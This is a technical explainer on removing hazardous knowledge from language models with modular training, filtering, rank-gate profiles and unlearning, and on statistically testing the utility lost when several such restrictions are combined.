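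| Method | General topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered training data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came close to filtering in every column, while fine-tuning almost completely reversed MaxEnt. GRAM therefore removes about as much ability as never training on the topic would, but this can leave a lot of ability in place. A ratio of 0.77 on removed topics is high, presumably because stories on different topics share most of their language.

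The 800-million-parameter model was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM again roughly matched the filtered models, and virology reached about 0.98 with its module on. The same held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the two largest sizes had only one run each. Larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects, but Roland and colleagues acknowledge that they were still better at those subjects in absolute terms than smaller models. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, no production Claude model uses GRAM.

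### Sixteen models from one training run

Each module can be turned on or off independently, so n modules give 2ⁿ configurations. Four modules give 16 configurations from one training run, while data filtering would need 16 runs, one for each.

Each added module also doubles the number of configurations to test. Twenty modules give 1,048,576 configurations, and at one hour each, a single machine would need about 120 years to test them all. Testing only pairs of restrictions would take 190 tests, but it could miss a loss that occurs only when three restrictions are combined.

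Even with four modules, Roland and colleagues report results for only 6 of the 16 configurations:

| Modules off | Modules on | Number of configurations | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | No |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | No |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | Yes |

Roland and colleagues don't report results for the configurations with exactly one module off, which would show the separate loss from each restriction. The sum of those losses therefore can't be compared with the combined loss, and the interaction between the restrictions is unknown.

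### What the tested combinations show

Their results do show how well the model handles general text when three or four modules are off together. The table gives compute ratios on general text.

| Test | Core robustness | All four off | Three off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Stories | 0.4 to 0.8 | about 0.93 | about 0.93 |
| Stories | 1 | 0.79 | – |
| Four technical subjects, 800 million parameters | 0.2 | about 1 | about 1 |
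| The same subjects with half the labels missing, 400 million parameters | 0.2 | 0.96 | – |

In the 800-million-parameter model, all four restrictions together caused almost no loss of performance on general text. These ratios compare GRAM with an ordinary model, so they also include any loss caused by the modular training.

The combined loss on a kept subject was also small. Virology performance was about the same with only the virology module on as with all four on. In another test on the stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of modules from 4 to 20, and the ratio on general topics stayed at about 0.88. If they again had at most one module on at a time, 19 or 20 restrictions together did no more damage there than three or four.

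The training schedule is a plausible reason. Most general batches ran with every module off, so training best prepared the fully restricted model for general text. Adding restrictions moves GRAM toward that configuration, whereas combining rank-gate profiles can produce settings that were never used in training.

The results for stories show how much this depends on core robustness. At 0, the modules never saw general text, and turning one on made the model worse at general text. At 1, one random module was always on for general text, and the core came to depend on it, so performance dropped sharply when all four were off. This resembles the backup components in GPT-2 small, because any one module was apparently enough and the damage appeared only when the last one was turned off. A developer who always left one module on during testing would miss this drop.

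Roland and colleagues also compared GRAM with LoRA adapters trained on top of a model pretrained only on general text. The two methods performed about equally well with one adapter or module on. With all four on, the adapters worsened performance in every category, while performance on the kept subjects held steady with GRAM. Tests with only one module on could not have revealed this difference, and the researchers don't yet know the cause.

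### How far to trust the untested combinations

The ten unreported configurations lie between ones that worked, so a large loss in any of them would be surprising. Other modular systems give some reason for caution, though. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) describes a model with five experts, which are parallel subnetworks that share the work on each token. The model performed almost as well with four experts active as with all five, but its mathematics and coding performance dropped substantially with fewer than four. The test limited the number of active experts rather than removing chosen subjects, but it shows that a model can lose little from one reduction and much more from the next.

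Modules can also support subjects other than their own. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) adds four learned prompts to a finished model, for instruction following, science, code and mathematics. Removing the mathematics prompt lowered a science test score by 6.54 points and raised a coding test score by 1.87 points. If GRAM's modules were similarly linked, restricting one subject would reduce performance on another.

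GRAM's results also measure only how well the model predicts text. Its ratios near 1 are encouraging, but they can't show whether the model still answers correctly when several modules are off, because with rank gates, accuracy sometimes fell even when prediction barely changed.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports accuracy for a method that moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts after pretraining. In one result, removing the experts for the target subject lowered WMDP accuracy from 81.8% to 62.9% and MMLU accuracy by 1.8 points. After further training, WMDP accuracy fell from 81.7% to 42.8% and MMLU accuracy fell by 2.0 points. Removing even a dedicated part of the network can therefore reduce general accuracy, and two such removals would lower MMLU accuracy by about 4 points if the losses added.

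### Labels and leaks

A developer using GRAM has to choose the restricted subjects and label the text before pretraining. A hazard that emerges later has no module, so the developer must either retrain or apply unlearning on top of the modules. *EMO* (2026) avoids labels because they are ambiguous and hard to obtain at pretraining scale. During training, it routes all the tokens in a document to experts from the same small group, so groups come to specialise on their own. However, there is no guarantee that any group will match a particular hazard, which is a drawback for access control.

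Missing labels are less of a problem for GRAM than for filtering. In the test with half the labels missing, unlabelled text updated the core and all four modules. With the modules off, the ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which treated all unlabelled text as general. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. GRAM probably handles missing labels better because, once labelled text has made a module specialise in virology, unlabelled virology text mostly changes that module too.

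Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge still leaks into the rest of the network. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed the module, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. In both studies, the researchers chose the missing labels at random. A real classifier would probably miss particular kinds of text repeatedly, and it is not yet known how well the modules would absorb those.

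The core can also learn a restricted subject by design. On the stories, raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved performance from 0.90 to 0.97 on general topics and from 0.88 to 1.04 on the topics that were kept, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on the topics that were removed. Stricter separation therefore makes the model somewhat less useful even before anyone switches off a module. In Shilov and colleagues' strictest version, the biology ratio was only 0.15 with the biology weights still on, so even approved users would have had a poor biology model. A looser version reached 0.70, though it left slightly more biology after removal. Nobody has tested whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation in GRAM.

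### Knowledge that belongs to two subjects

Some text belongs to more than one subject, but Shilov and colleagues gave each article only its highest-scoring category. An article on radiation damage in viruses would therefore count as biology or physics, but not both. If GRAM sent it to the nuclear module, a virologist without that module could miss information relevant to virology.

Sending the text to both modules would avoid this but could teach them the same general skills. Virology and nuclear physics papers both use statistics, for example, so each module might learn some of it. Switching off one module would then do no harm, but switching off both could make the model worse at statistics. Roland and colleagues reduced this risk by including general scientific papers in the core's training text. They didn't test whether modules duplicated skills in this way, and they accept that clean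 separation may be impossible when a hazardous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

### Filtering combined with other restrictions

Shilov and colleagues also compared a weak filter, which removed biology articles, with a strict filter, which removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. The table converts their results into compute ratios.

| Method | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
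|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Strict filter | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The model trained with the strict filter scored low on neighbouring subjects because the filter deleted articles about them. Scores on general subjects improved because training ran for the same number of steps on the remaining text, so more steps went to those subjects. Several pretraining filters can therefore be combined without lowering scores on distant subjects, at least while enough other text remains to replace what they remove.

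Adding a second restriction during pretraining can reduce a model's utility. *DETER* (2026) applies gradient ascent to the documents that a filter rejects with the highest scores. Compared with filtering alone, this more than doubled the fine-tuning an attacker needed at every model size. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting general text, though larger models gained more resistance for the same decline.

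Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like data filtering, to fail when a user puts the missing knowledge in the prompt, so the model may still need a filter at run time. One reply in the discussion under an online summary by Roland and colleagues suggests that developers monitor what users supply. If such a monitor only blocks prompts, its cost is easy to bound. A question goes unanswered or wrong only if the monitor blocks it or the model fails on it, so:

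combined loss ≤ loss from the modules + share of questions blocked

Developers have to measure the loss from turning off a set of modules by turning them all off in the same test. They could then add or adjust the monitor without retesting every module configuration.

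## How to evaluate a model under several restrictions

Testing the accuracy loss from each restriction separately can't give a developer a safe upper limit on the combined loss, unless the restrictions are all filters that only block requests. Otherwise, someone has to test the model with every restriction in force. Even that test can mislead if the developer used the same questions to choose the restrictions, or if it has too few questions to detect a loss as small as the developer's tolerance.

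Much of the recent statistical work on this problem is about compressed models. It applies to restricted models because both are supposed to stay as useful as the original. But restricted models may change their answers at different rates than compressed ones, so a developer should measure those rates instead of relying on the ones found for compressed models.

### Fix the tolerance and the retain set

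A developer has to set the tolerance for utility loss before seeing the results, because someone who has already measured a loss of 1.8 points can easily decide that 2 points was acceptable all along. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None stated a numerical tolerance in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a figure that came from the results.

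The retain set needs subjects adjacent to the restricted domains and subjects distant from them, with a separate score and tolerance for each group. Performance is most likely to drop on adjacent subjects, and pooling them with a larger number of distant questions would hide the drop. Distant subjects also need testing because SmolLM2-1.7B's large combined loss appeared there.

Standard benchmarks can miss losses in both groups. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generated harmless test questions, some close to the unlearned material and others further away. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of questions that the original model could answer. Because the method looks for weak spots, this isn't a failure rate for ordinary use, but it is a good reason to add newly written questions to fixed benchmarks.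 *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests one way to write them, by applying the format of the unlearned answers, such as step-by-step instructions, to harmless topics.

### Choose on one half and report on the other

Developers usually test many candidate restrictions and keep the one with the best score. That score is probably too high, because the candidate was partly lucky on those particular questions. Suppose 40 candidates all have a true loss of 2 points, and chance adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points to each measurement. The luckiest of the 40 errors would be about 4.3 points on average, so the winner would appear to gain 2.3 points. In practice, candidates are tested on the same questions, which makes their errors similar and the effect smaller.

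Vanagas and colleagues therefore divided every question set in half before measuring anything. They searched for rank-gate profiles on one half, then evaluated the chosen profiles once on the other. The table compares results on the two halves for Qwen3-1.7B, in percentage points. The suppression columns cover only the domain each profile targets.

| Profiles in force | Suppression, search half | Suppression, held-out half | Adjacent loss, search half | Adjacent loss, held-out half |
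|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | −2.9 | 1.7 |
| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | −1.7 | 2.3 |
| Cyber | 3.4 | −1.0 | −2.3 | 0.6 |
| All three | – | – | 6.4 | 4.1 |

On the held-out questions, the chemistry profile's apparent suppression shrank by two-thirds, and the cybersecurity profile slightly raised cybersecurity accuracy. All three profiles seemed to improve accuracy on adjacent subjects on the search half of the questions, but lowered it on the held-out half.

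Selection also created a false interaction. On the search half, the separate losses summed to −6.9 points and the combined loss was 6.4, so the interaction appeared to be 13.3 points. It was −0.5 points on the held-out half. The search had picked single profiles with lucky scores, but nobody had picked the combination for its score, so most of that luck was missing when the profiles ran together. A developer who used only the search half would have reported a large interaction that doesn't appear on new questions.

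The search rescored its candidates on random resamples of the questions, but this gave too little protection against luck because every resample came from the same half. Conclusions about security also changed on the held-out half, where 35 of 180 comparisons suggested that adding a profile weakened an existing restriction, compared with 102 on the search half.

The held-out half of the questions gives an independent test only once. If the developer adjusts a restriction after seeing the results and tests again on the same questions, those questions have been used to choose the restrictions and are no longer held out. Anyone who expects to make revisions should keep a third set in reserve.

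### Which combinations to run

Three restrictions give eight configurations: the unrestricted model, each restriction alone, each pair, and all three. Running all eight shows whether an interaction comes from a pair or needs all three restrictions. If L is the loss under the restrictions named in its subscript, then:

three-way term = L_ABC − L_AB − L_AC − L_BC + L_A + L_B + L_C

On distant subjects, Qwen3's total interaction was −0.2 points on the held-out half. By this formula, this is the sum of +1.4 points from the three pairs and −1.6 from the three-way term. Both figures could be due to chance on a set of about 500 questions, but they illustrate how effects that cancel can produce a total near zero.

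Some researchers use "three-way interaction" for the total interaction, including whatever the pairs contribute. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests all 27 combinations of three kinds of instruction at three levels each, but defines the three-way interaction by subtracting only the three separate effects from the combined effect.

As restrictions are added, running every configuration soon becomes impractical. A fractional factorial design runs only a balanced selection of the configurations. The drawback is aliasing, where some effects always appear together in the selected runs, so no analysis can separate them.

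Vanagas and colleagues used such a design for their four SmolLM2 runs. Each profile had two versions, one that their search rule selected and a stronger one that suppressed more. The three profiles could therefore be combined in eight ways, and they ran the four combinations with an even number of stronger versions. The losses in the last column are invented to show what can go wrong.

| Run | Biology profile | Chemistry profile | Cyber profile | Invented loss with all three |
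|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected | Selected | Selected | 10 |
| 2 | Selected | Stronger | Stronger | 20 |
| 3 | Stronger | Selected | Stronger | 10 |
| 4 | Stronger | Stronger | Selected | 10 |

Each run measured its three profiles alone, in pairs and all together. Every pair of versions from different domains occurred in exactly one run, so four runs covered all 12 pairs but only half of the eight triples.

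In the invented results, the loss is 20 points when the stronger chemistry and stronger cybersecurity profiles are used together, and 10 points otherwise. The biology version has no effect, but the average loss is 10 with the stronger biology profile and 15 with the selected one, so the stronger version appears to reduce the loss by 5 points. This happens because the design can't distinguish an effect of the biology version from an interaction between the chemistry and cybersecurity versions. The other two domains have the same problem, and four runs can't estimate the three-way interaction among versions.

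Larger designs can separate more effects. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains that a resolution V design keeps single effects and pair interactions separate from one another. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used one to test five changes to a small language model with 16 runs instead of 32, each repeated with a second random seed. In that design, the interaction between any two changes is mixed with the three-way interaction among the other three. Repeating the runs shows how much results vary by chance but doesn't separate these interactions. A complete design for ten restrictions takes 1,024 runs, while a standard resolution V design takes 128.

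Sengupta tested changes meant to improve a model with only about 51 million active parameters, but one result is relevant to restrictions. An extra gate on the attention layers (not a rank gate) lowered prediction error by 0.019 when added alone to the basic model, but gave no benefit on average across the 16 combinations of changes. Testing the gate alone was a poor guide to its effect alongside other changes.

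*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes a health service trial called ENACT, which for logistical reasons ran only 32 of the 64 combinations of six changes. The researchers recognised that the three-way interactions they estimated were mixed with other three-way interactions. This mixing, called aliasing, does little harm if interactions among three or more factors are small. That assumption is risky for restrictions, because margins can stay positive under every pair and turn negative under three. If a developer switched three restrictions on and off in the pattern of the table, the four runs would be the unrestricted model and the three pairs, so the developer would never test all three together. Fractional designs are useful for finding which restrictions cause a loss, but before release the developer still has to run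 each combination that users will have.

### Compare answers one question at a time

The restricted and unrestricted models should answer the same questions. Let N be the number of questions, b the number that the restrictions turn from right to wrong, and c the number they turn from wrong to right. Then:

collateral loss = (b − c) / N

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison because the same questions tend to be hard for both models, and pairing cancels out this shared difficulty. Treating the scores as independent can overstate the standard error, so a real loss could be mistaken for noise. If both models score about 50% and disagree on 10% of questions, the standard error would be about 2.2 times too large, according to Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) in *When LLMs get significantly worse*.

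McNemar's test uses only the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the restrictions caused no net loss, each changed answer would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. For b losses and c gains, the one-sided p-value is therefore the probability of at least b heads in b + c fair coin tosses. Kübler and colleagues used this test to detect a drop of 0.29 points in a compressed 70-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 questions (p = 0.025).

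The adjacent subjects in the Qwen3 experiment had far fewer questions. Their reported losses move in steps of about 0.58 points, which implies roughly 172 questions in each half. The combined loss of 4.1 points is therefore a net loss of 7 questions, and the separate losses are 3, 4 and 1. If the restricted model lost 7 correct answers and gained none, the p-value would be 1/128, or 0.008. If it lost 15 and gained 8, the p-value would be 0.105. Only the first result is statistically significant, even though the net loss is the same, so a report should always give both counts, b and c.

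Three further checks keep the error estimate honest:

- Run the unrestricted model twice. Kübler and colleagues found that a simple rerun, or a change of hardware or software that should have no effect, changed whether 1.3 to 2.8% of answers were correct. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds such a null test into its method and also draws on the use of positive controls, which are changes known to cause damage. An evaluation that can't detect known damage won't detect unknown damage either.
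- Treat related questions as a group. Several questions about one passage carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.
- Avoid the usual normal approximation for small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that nominal 95% intervals for a model's accuracy on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single score, and Bayesian methods for more complex cases.

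Restrictions that involve training also need repeated training runs, because a different random seed produces different weights. Adding evaluation questions doesn't measure how much the result depends on the seed.

### "No significant loss" is not "no loss"

In the example with 15 answers lost and 8 gained, a developer could truthfully report no significant loss. But the measured loss is 4.1 points with a standard error of 2.8, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the loss is 4.1 + 1.645 × 2.8, or about 8.7 points. The test was too small to detect a loss, and a smaller test would have made "no significant loss" even easier to report.

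A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the loss is at least as large as the tolerance m, and rejects it only if the data rule that out:

collateral loss + 1.645 × standard error < m

With a tolerance of one point, the example fails by a wide margin. A restriction can cause a statistically significant loss and still pass, if the test is large enough to show that the loss is below the tolerance. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, similarly reports a statistically significant difference between the two languages for four models, but every difference was well within the benchmark's margin of 10 points.

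Many published evaluations are inconclusive. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, covering models from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. In the older of two groups, 69% of comparisons showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. In the newer group, 78% showed neither, although the newer compression methods did less damage.

### How many questions a one-point tolerance needs

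The required number depends on how often answers change. If p is the share of questions where exactly one of the two models is right, m the tolerance and d the true loss, then a test with an 80% chance of passing needs about:

N = p × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (m − d))²

Singh gives this formula for a true loss of zero and a two-sided equivalence test, which also has to rule out a large gain. The formula should use 1.282 instead of 0.842 for that test, which raises the required sample size by about 39%. The formula is correct as it stands for a developer concerned only about losses.

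| Share of answers that change | Tolerance 2 points, no true loss | Tolerance 1 point, no true loss | Tolerance 1 point, true loss 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 310 | 1,240 | 4,950 |
| 5% | 770 | 3,090 | 12,370 |
| 14% | 2,160 | 8,660 | 34,620 |

The 14% row uses the typical rate Singh found for compressed models on MMLU. At that rate, testing a restriction with a true loss of half a point would require more than twice as many questions as MMLU contains. Halving the gap between the tolerance and the true loss quadruples the number of questions needed.

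With 172 adjacent questions, a harmless restriction would need a tolerance of at least 4.2 points to have an 80% chance of passing if 5% of answers change, and at least 7.1 points if 14% change. One point is less than two questions. The held-out results for adjacent subjects therefore can't show that any of the Qwen3 profiles, alone or combined, meets a one-point tolerance. The distant set was about three times as large, so it would support a tolerance of 2.5 to 4.1 points under the same assumptions.

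A developer with too few adjacent questions can add neighbouring subjects, write new questions, or declare a looser tolerance for that group. For a large set, Kübler and colleagues propose a way to use less compute. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness and found that its answers to 5,604 of 12,032 questions never switched between right and wrong. Dropping those questions nearly halved the test but kept 86% of the answer changes that one compression method caused. For a fixed tolerance, the dropped questions still have to count in N.

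Leaving out questions whose answers stay stable under a little randomness is risky when testing combined restrictions. These questions probably include those with large margins, which the model still answers correctly under each restriction alone but may get wrong when several act together. The reduced set would therefore leave out the evidence of a threshold effect.

### What accuracy misses

Accuracy can stay about the same even when many answers change, because losses and gains can cancel. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call these changes flips in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. In their tests, compression changed accuracy by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, accuracy was exactly the same before and after compression, but in 128 of those the original and compressed models got different questions right.

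It may seem odd that a damaged model gains nearly as many answers as it loses. Dutta and colleagues explain it by the gap between a model's two most probable answers, which is usually smaller when the model is wrong. In a compressed 13-billion-parameter model, 7.7% of wrong answers changed, compared with 3.2% of right ones. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives the rate at which small random disturbances change the top choice:

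share of changed choices ≈ ½ × density of gaps near zero × average size of the change in the gap

If the density is 0.2 per unit of score and the gap changes by 0.5 units on average, about 5% of choices change. The formula applies to small random changes, but stacked restrictions may push margins steadily downwards, and then losses will outnumber gains.

Researchers disagree about how much weight flips deserve. Dutta and colleagues found that models with more flips wrote worse replies in open-ended conversations, so they treat flips as a warning of problems that accuracy doesn't measure. Kübler and colleagues object that some flips are harmless noise. They compared two compressed versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, with flip rates of 8.7% and 9.0%. Only the second had lost accuracy, but a fixed limit on flips would have passed both or failed both. For a restricted model, it makes sense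 to report flips and investigate a high rate, but base the pass or fail decision on the net loss.

Margins give earlier warning than flips. Perplexity covers fluency, but it is an average too, so tokens that become more likely can offset tokens that become less likely. Dutta and colleagues recommend adding the KL divergence, which averages how far the two models' predictions differ at each token. These differences are never negative, so they can't cancel.

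An evaluation should measure false refusals on both ordinary traffic and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because the rates differ widely between the two. It should also test long tasks separately, because small losses and false blocks accumulate across steps.

The scoring rule can also create an apparent loss. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text on a school mathematics test, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If a restriction makes a model phrase its answers differently, a rigid rule could count right answers as wrong. Evaluators should choose the rule before testing and read a sample of the answers that were scored as right without the restriction but wrong with it.

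### Whether knowledge is gone or only hidden

A low score on WMDP can mean that the model no longer has the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but doesn't use it in its answers. A common way to check is to train a small model, called a probe, to predict the right answer from the restricted model's internal activity. If the probe does well on questions the restricted model gets wrong, the restricted model probably still has the knowledge.

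Vanagas and colleagues trained linear probes on the search half and scored them on the held-out half. Their first comparison was a probe trained on shuffled answers, which shows what a probe scores without useful information. Their second was an unrestricted model whose scores for the four answer letters they swapped after it finished computing. The swap leaves the model's knowledge intact but makes its answers wrong, so this model represents pure hiding. On the held-out half, hiding in the deployed profiles was 13% of that level for biology, 7% for chemistry and −5% for cybersecurity. Chemistry had appeared to reach 53% on the search half.

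These results are evidence of removal, but only of knowledge that a linear probe can detect. The chemistry probe was weak even on the unrestricted model, where it scored 34.3% and the model scored 47.8%. Probes at successive layers could also detect the remaining knowledge after every gate, which is unsurprising because the profiles suppressed so little.

Whether unlearning seems to have removed knowledge depends on the probe used to test for it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a text-generating decoder at each layer of models unlearned on three benchmarks, including WMDP, and found that most methods mainly stopped the information from reaching the output. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports a readout of whether a model recognises the right answer, which stayed at 0.90 in a model protected by circuit breaking. In a 9-billion-parameter model, RMU lowered the readout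 from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for items the model didn't know. The two results may be compatible, because a trained decoder could recover information that a simpler readout misses, so finding knowledge with a probe is stronger evidence than failing to find it.

The same readout can detect unintended damage. When only cybersecurity was unlearned, the readout fell from 0.91 to 0.68 for biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 for chemistry. The researchers describe both subjects as still readable, but the separate effects already overlap, which matters to a developer who plans to restrict all three.

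The useful comparison for a probe is with a model that never learned the material, because chance isn't always the right baseline. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) retrained an image classifier from scratch without one class of image. A probe still recognised 45.1% of the images in that class, because training the probe had taught it something about the class. Developers of large language models can rarely afford to train a comparison model like this from scratch.

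Vanagas and colleagues also tried to detect hidden knowledge without looking inside the model. They reasoned that if adding a second profile undid part of a restriction, the restriction had probably hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Before reading the held-out half, they registered a prediction that profiles that hid more knowledge, as measured by the probes, would lose more of their suppression when combined with others.

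The correlation across 13 profiles was 0.88 (p = 0.0001) on the search half but −0.39 (p = 0.19) on the held-out half, so the test failed. Selection had inflated both quantities on the search half, which made them appear to agree. On new questions, none of the 13 profiles lost suppression on average, so there was little loss to predict. Developers shouldn't rely on combined restrictions to expose hidden knowledge.

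### The procedure applied to three restrictions

Suppose a developer wants to restrict biology by unlearning, chemistry with a rank-gate profile, and cybersecurity with a filter that blocks requests. The developer will accept a loss of up to one point on distant subjects and three on adjacent ones. The developer divides 12,000 distant and 3,000 adjacent questions into three equal parts, each covering every subject. One part is for the search, one is for the report, and one is kept in reserve.

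A trial on the search questions shows that all three restrictions together change about 6% of distant answers. By the formula, a one-point tolerance then needs about 3,700 questions if there is no true loss, and each part has 4,000. The developer chooses the settings on the search questions, fixes them, and runs all eight configurations on the reporting questions. A blocked question counts as a wrong answer. These are the invented results for distant subjects:

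| Restrictions in force | Answers lost | Answers gained | Loss (points) | Upper limit (points) | Within one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 60 | 52 | 0.20 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Chemistry | 70 | 58 | 0.30 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Cyber | 12 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.44 | Yes |
| Biology and chemistry | 150 | 90 | 1.50 | 2.14 | No |
| Biology and cyber | 70 | 52 | 0.45 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Chemistry and cyber | 80 | 57 | 0.58 | 1.06 | Not established |
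| All three | 159 | 89 | 1.75 | 2.40 | No |

Each restriction passes alone, but the full set fails. The one-sided lower limit on its loss is 1.10 points, so the data show that the loss exceeds the tolerance. The full set passes on the 1,000 adjacent questions, where it loses 48 correct answers and gains 36, a net loss of 1.2 points with an upper limit of 2.7. It has to pass in both groups, so it is not ready for release.

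The developer doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because it decided in advance that release depends on passing both tests. Searching all the subjects and configurations for significant losses would require a correction, because in 36 tests at the 5% level, nearly two would be significant by chance on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies Holm's correction to every comparison. For 36 tests, Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on until one fails.

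The separate losses sum to 0.80 points, so the interaction is 0.95 points. The biology and chemistry restrictions together cause a loss 1.0 point larger than the sum of their separate losses, while the other pairs and the three-way term contribute almost nothing. The developer looks at the margins under those two restrictions. If the reductions in the margins add up, the cause is the threshold effect, and a milder setting for either restriction should help. If the joint reduction is larger than the sum, the chemistry profile may be closing gates that the model relies on after biology unlearning, and closing different gates might avoid the problem.

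The developer returns to the search questions and chooses a new chemistry profile with the biology unlearning already in place. Before the final test, the new combination also has to pass the checks on WMDP, perplexity, false refusals and long tasks, since a profile that does less damage may also restrict less. The developer then runs the final test once, on the reserve questions. If this combination also fails, the developer has to collect new questions before trying again, because no unused ones are left.
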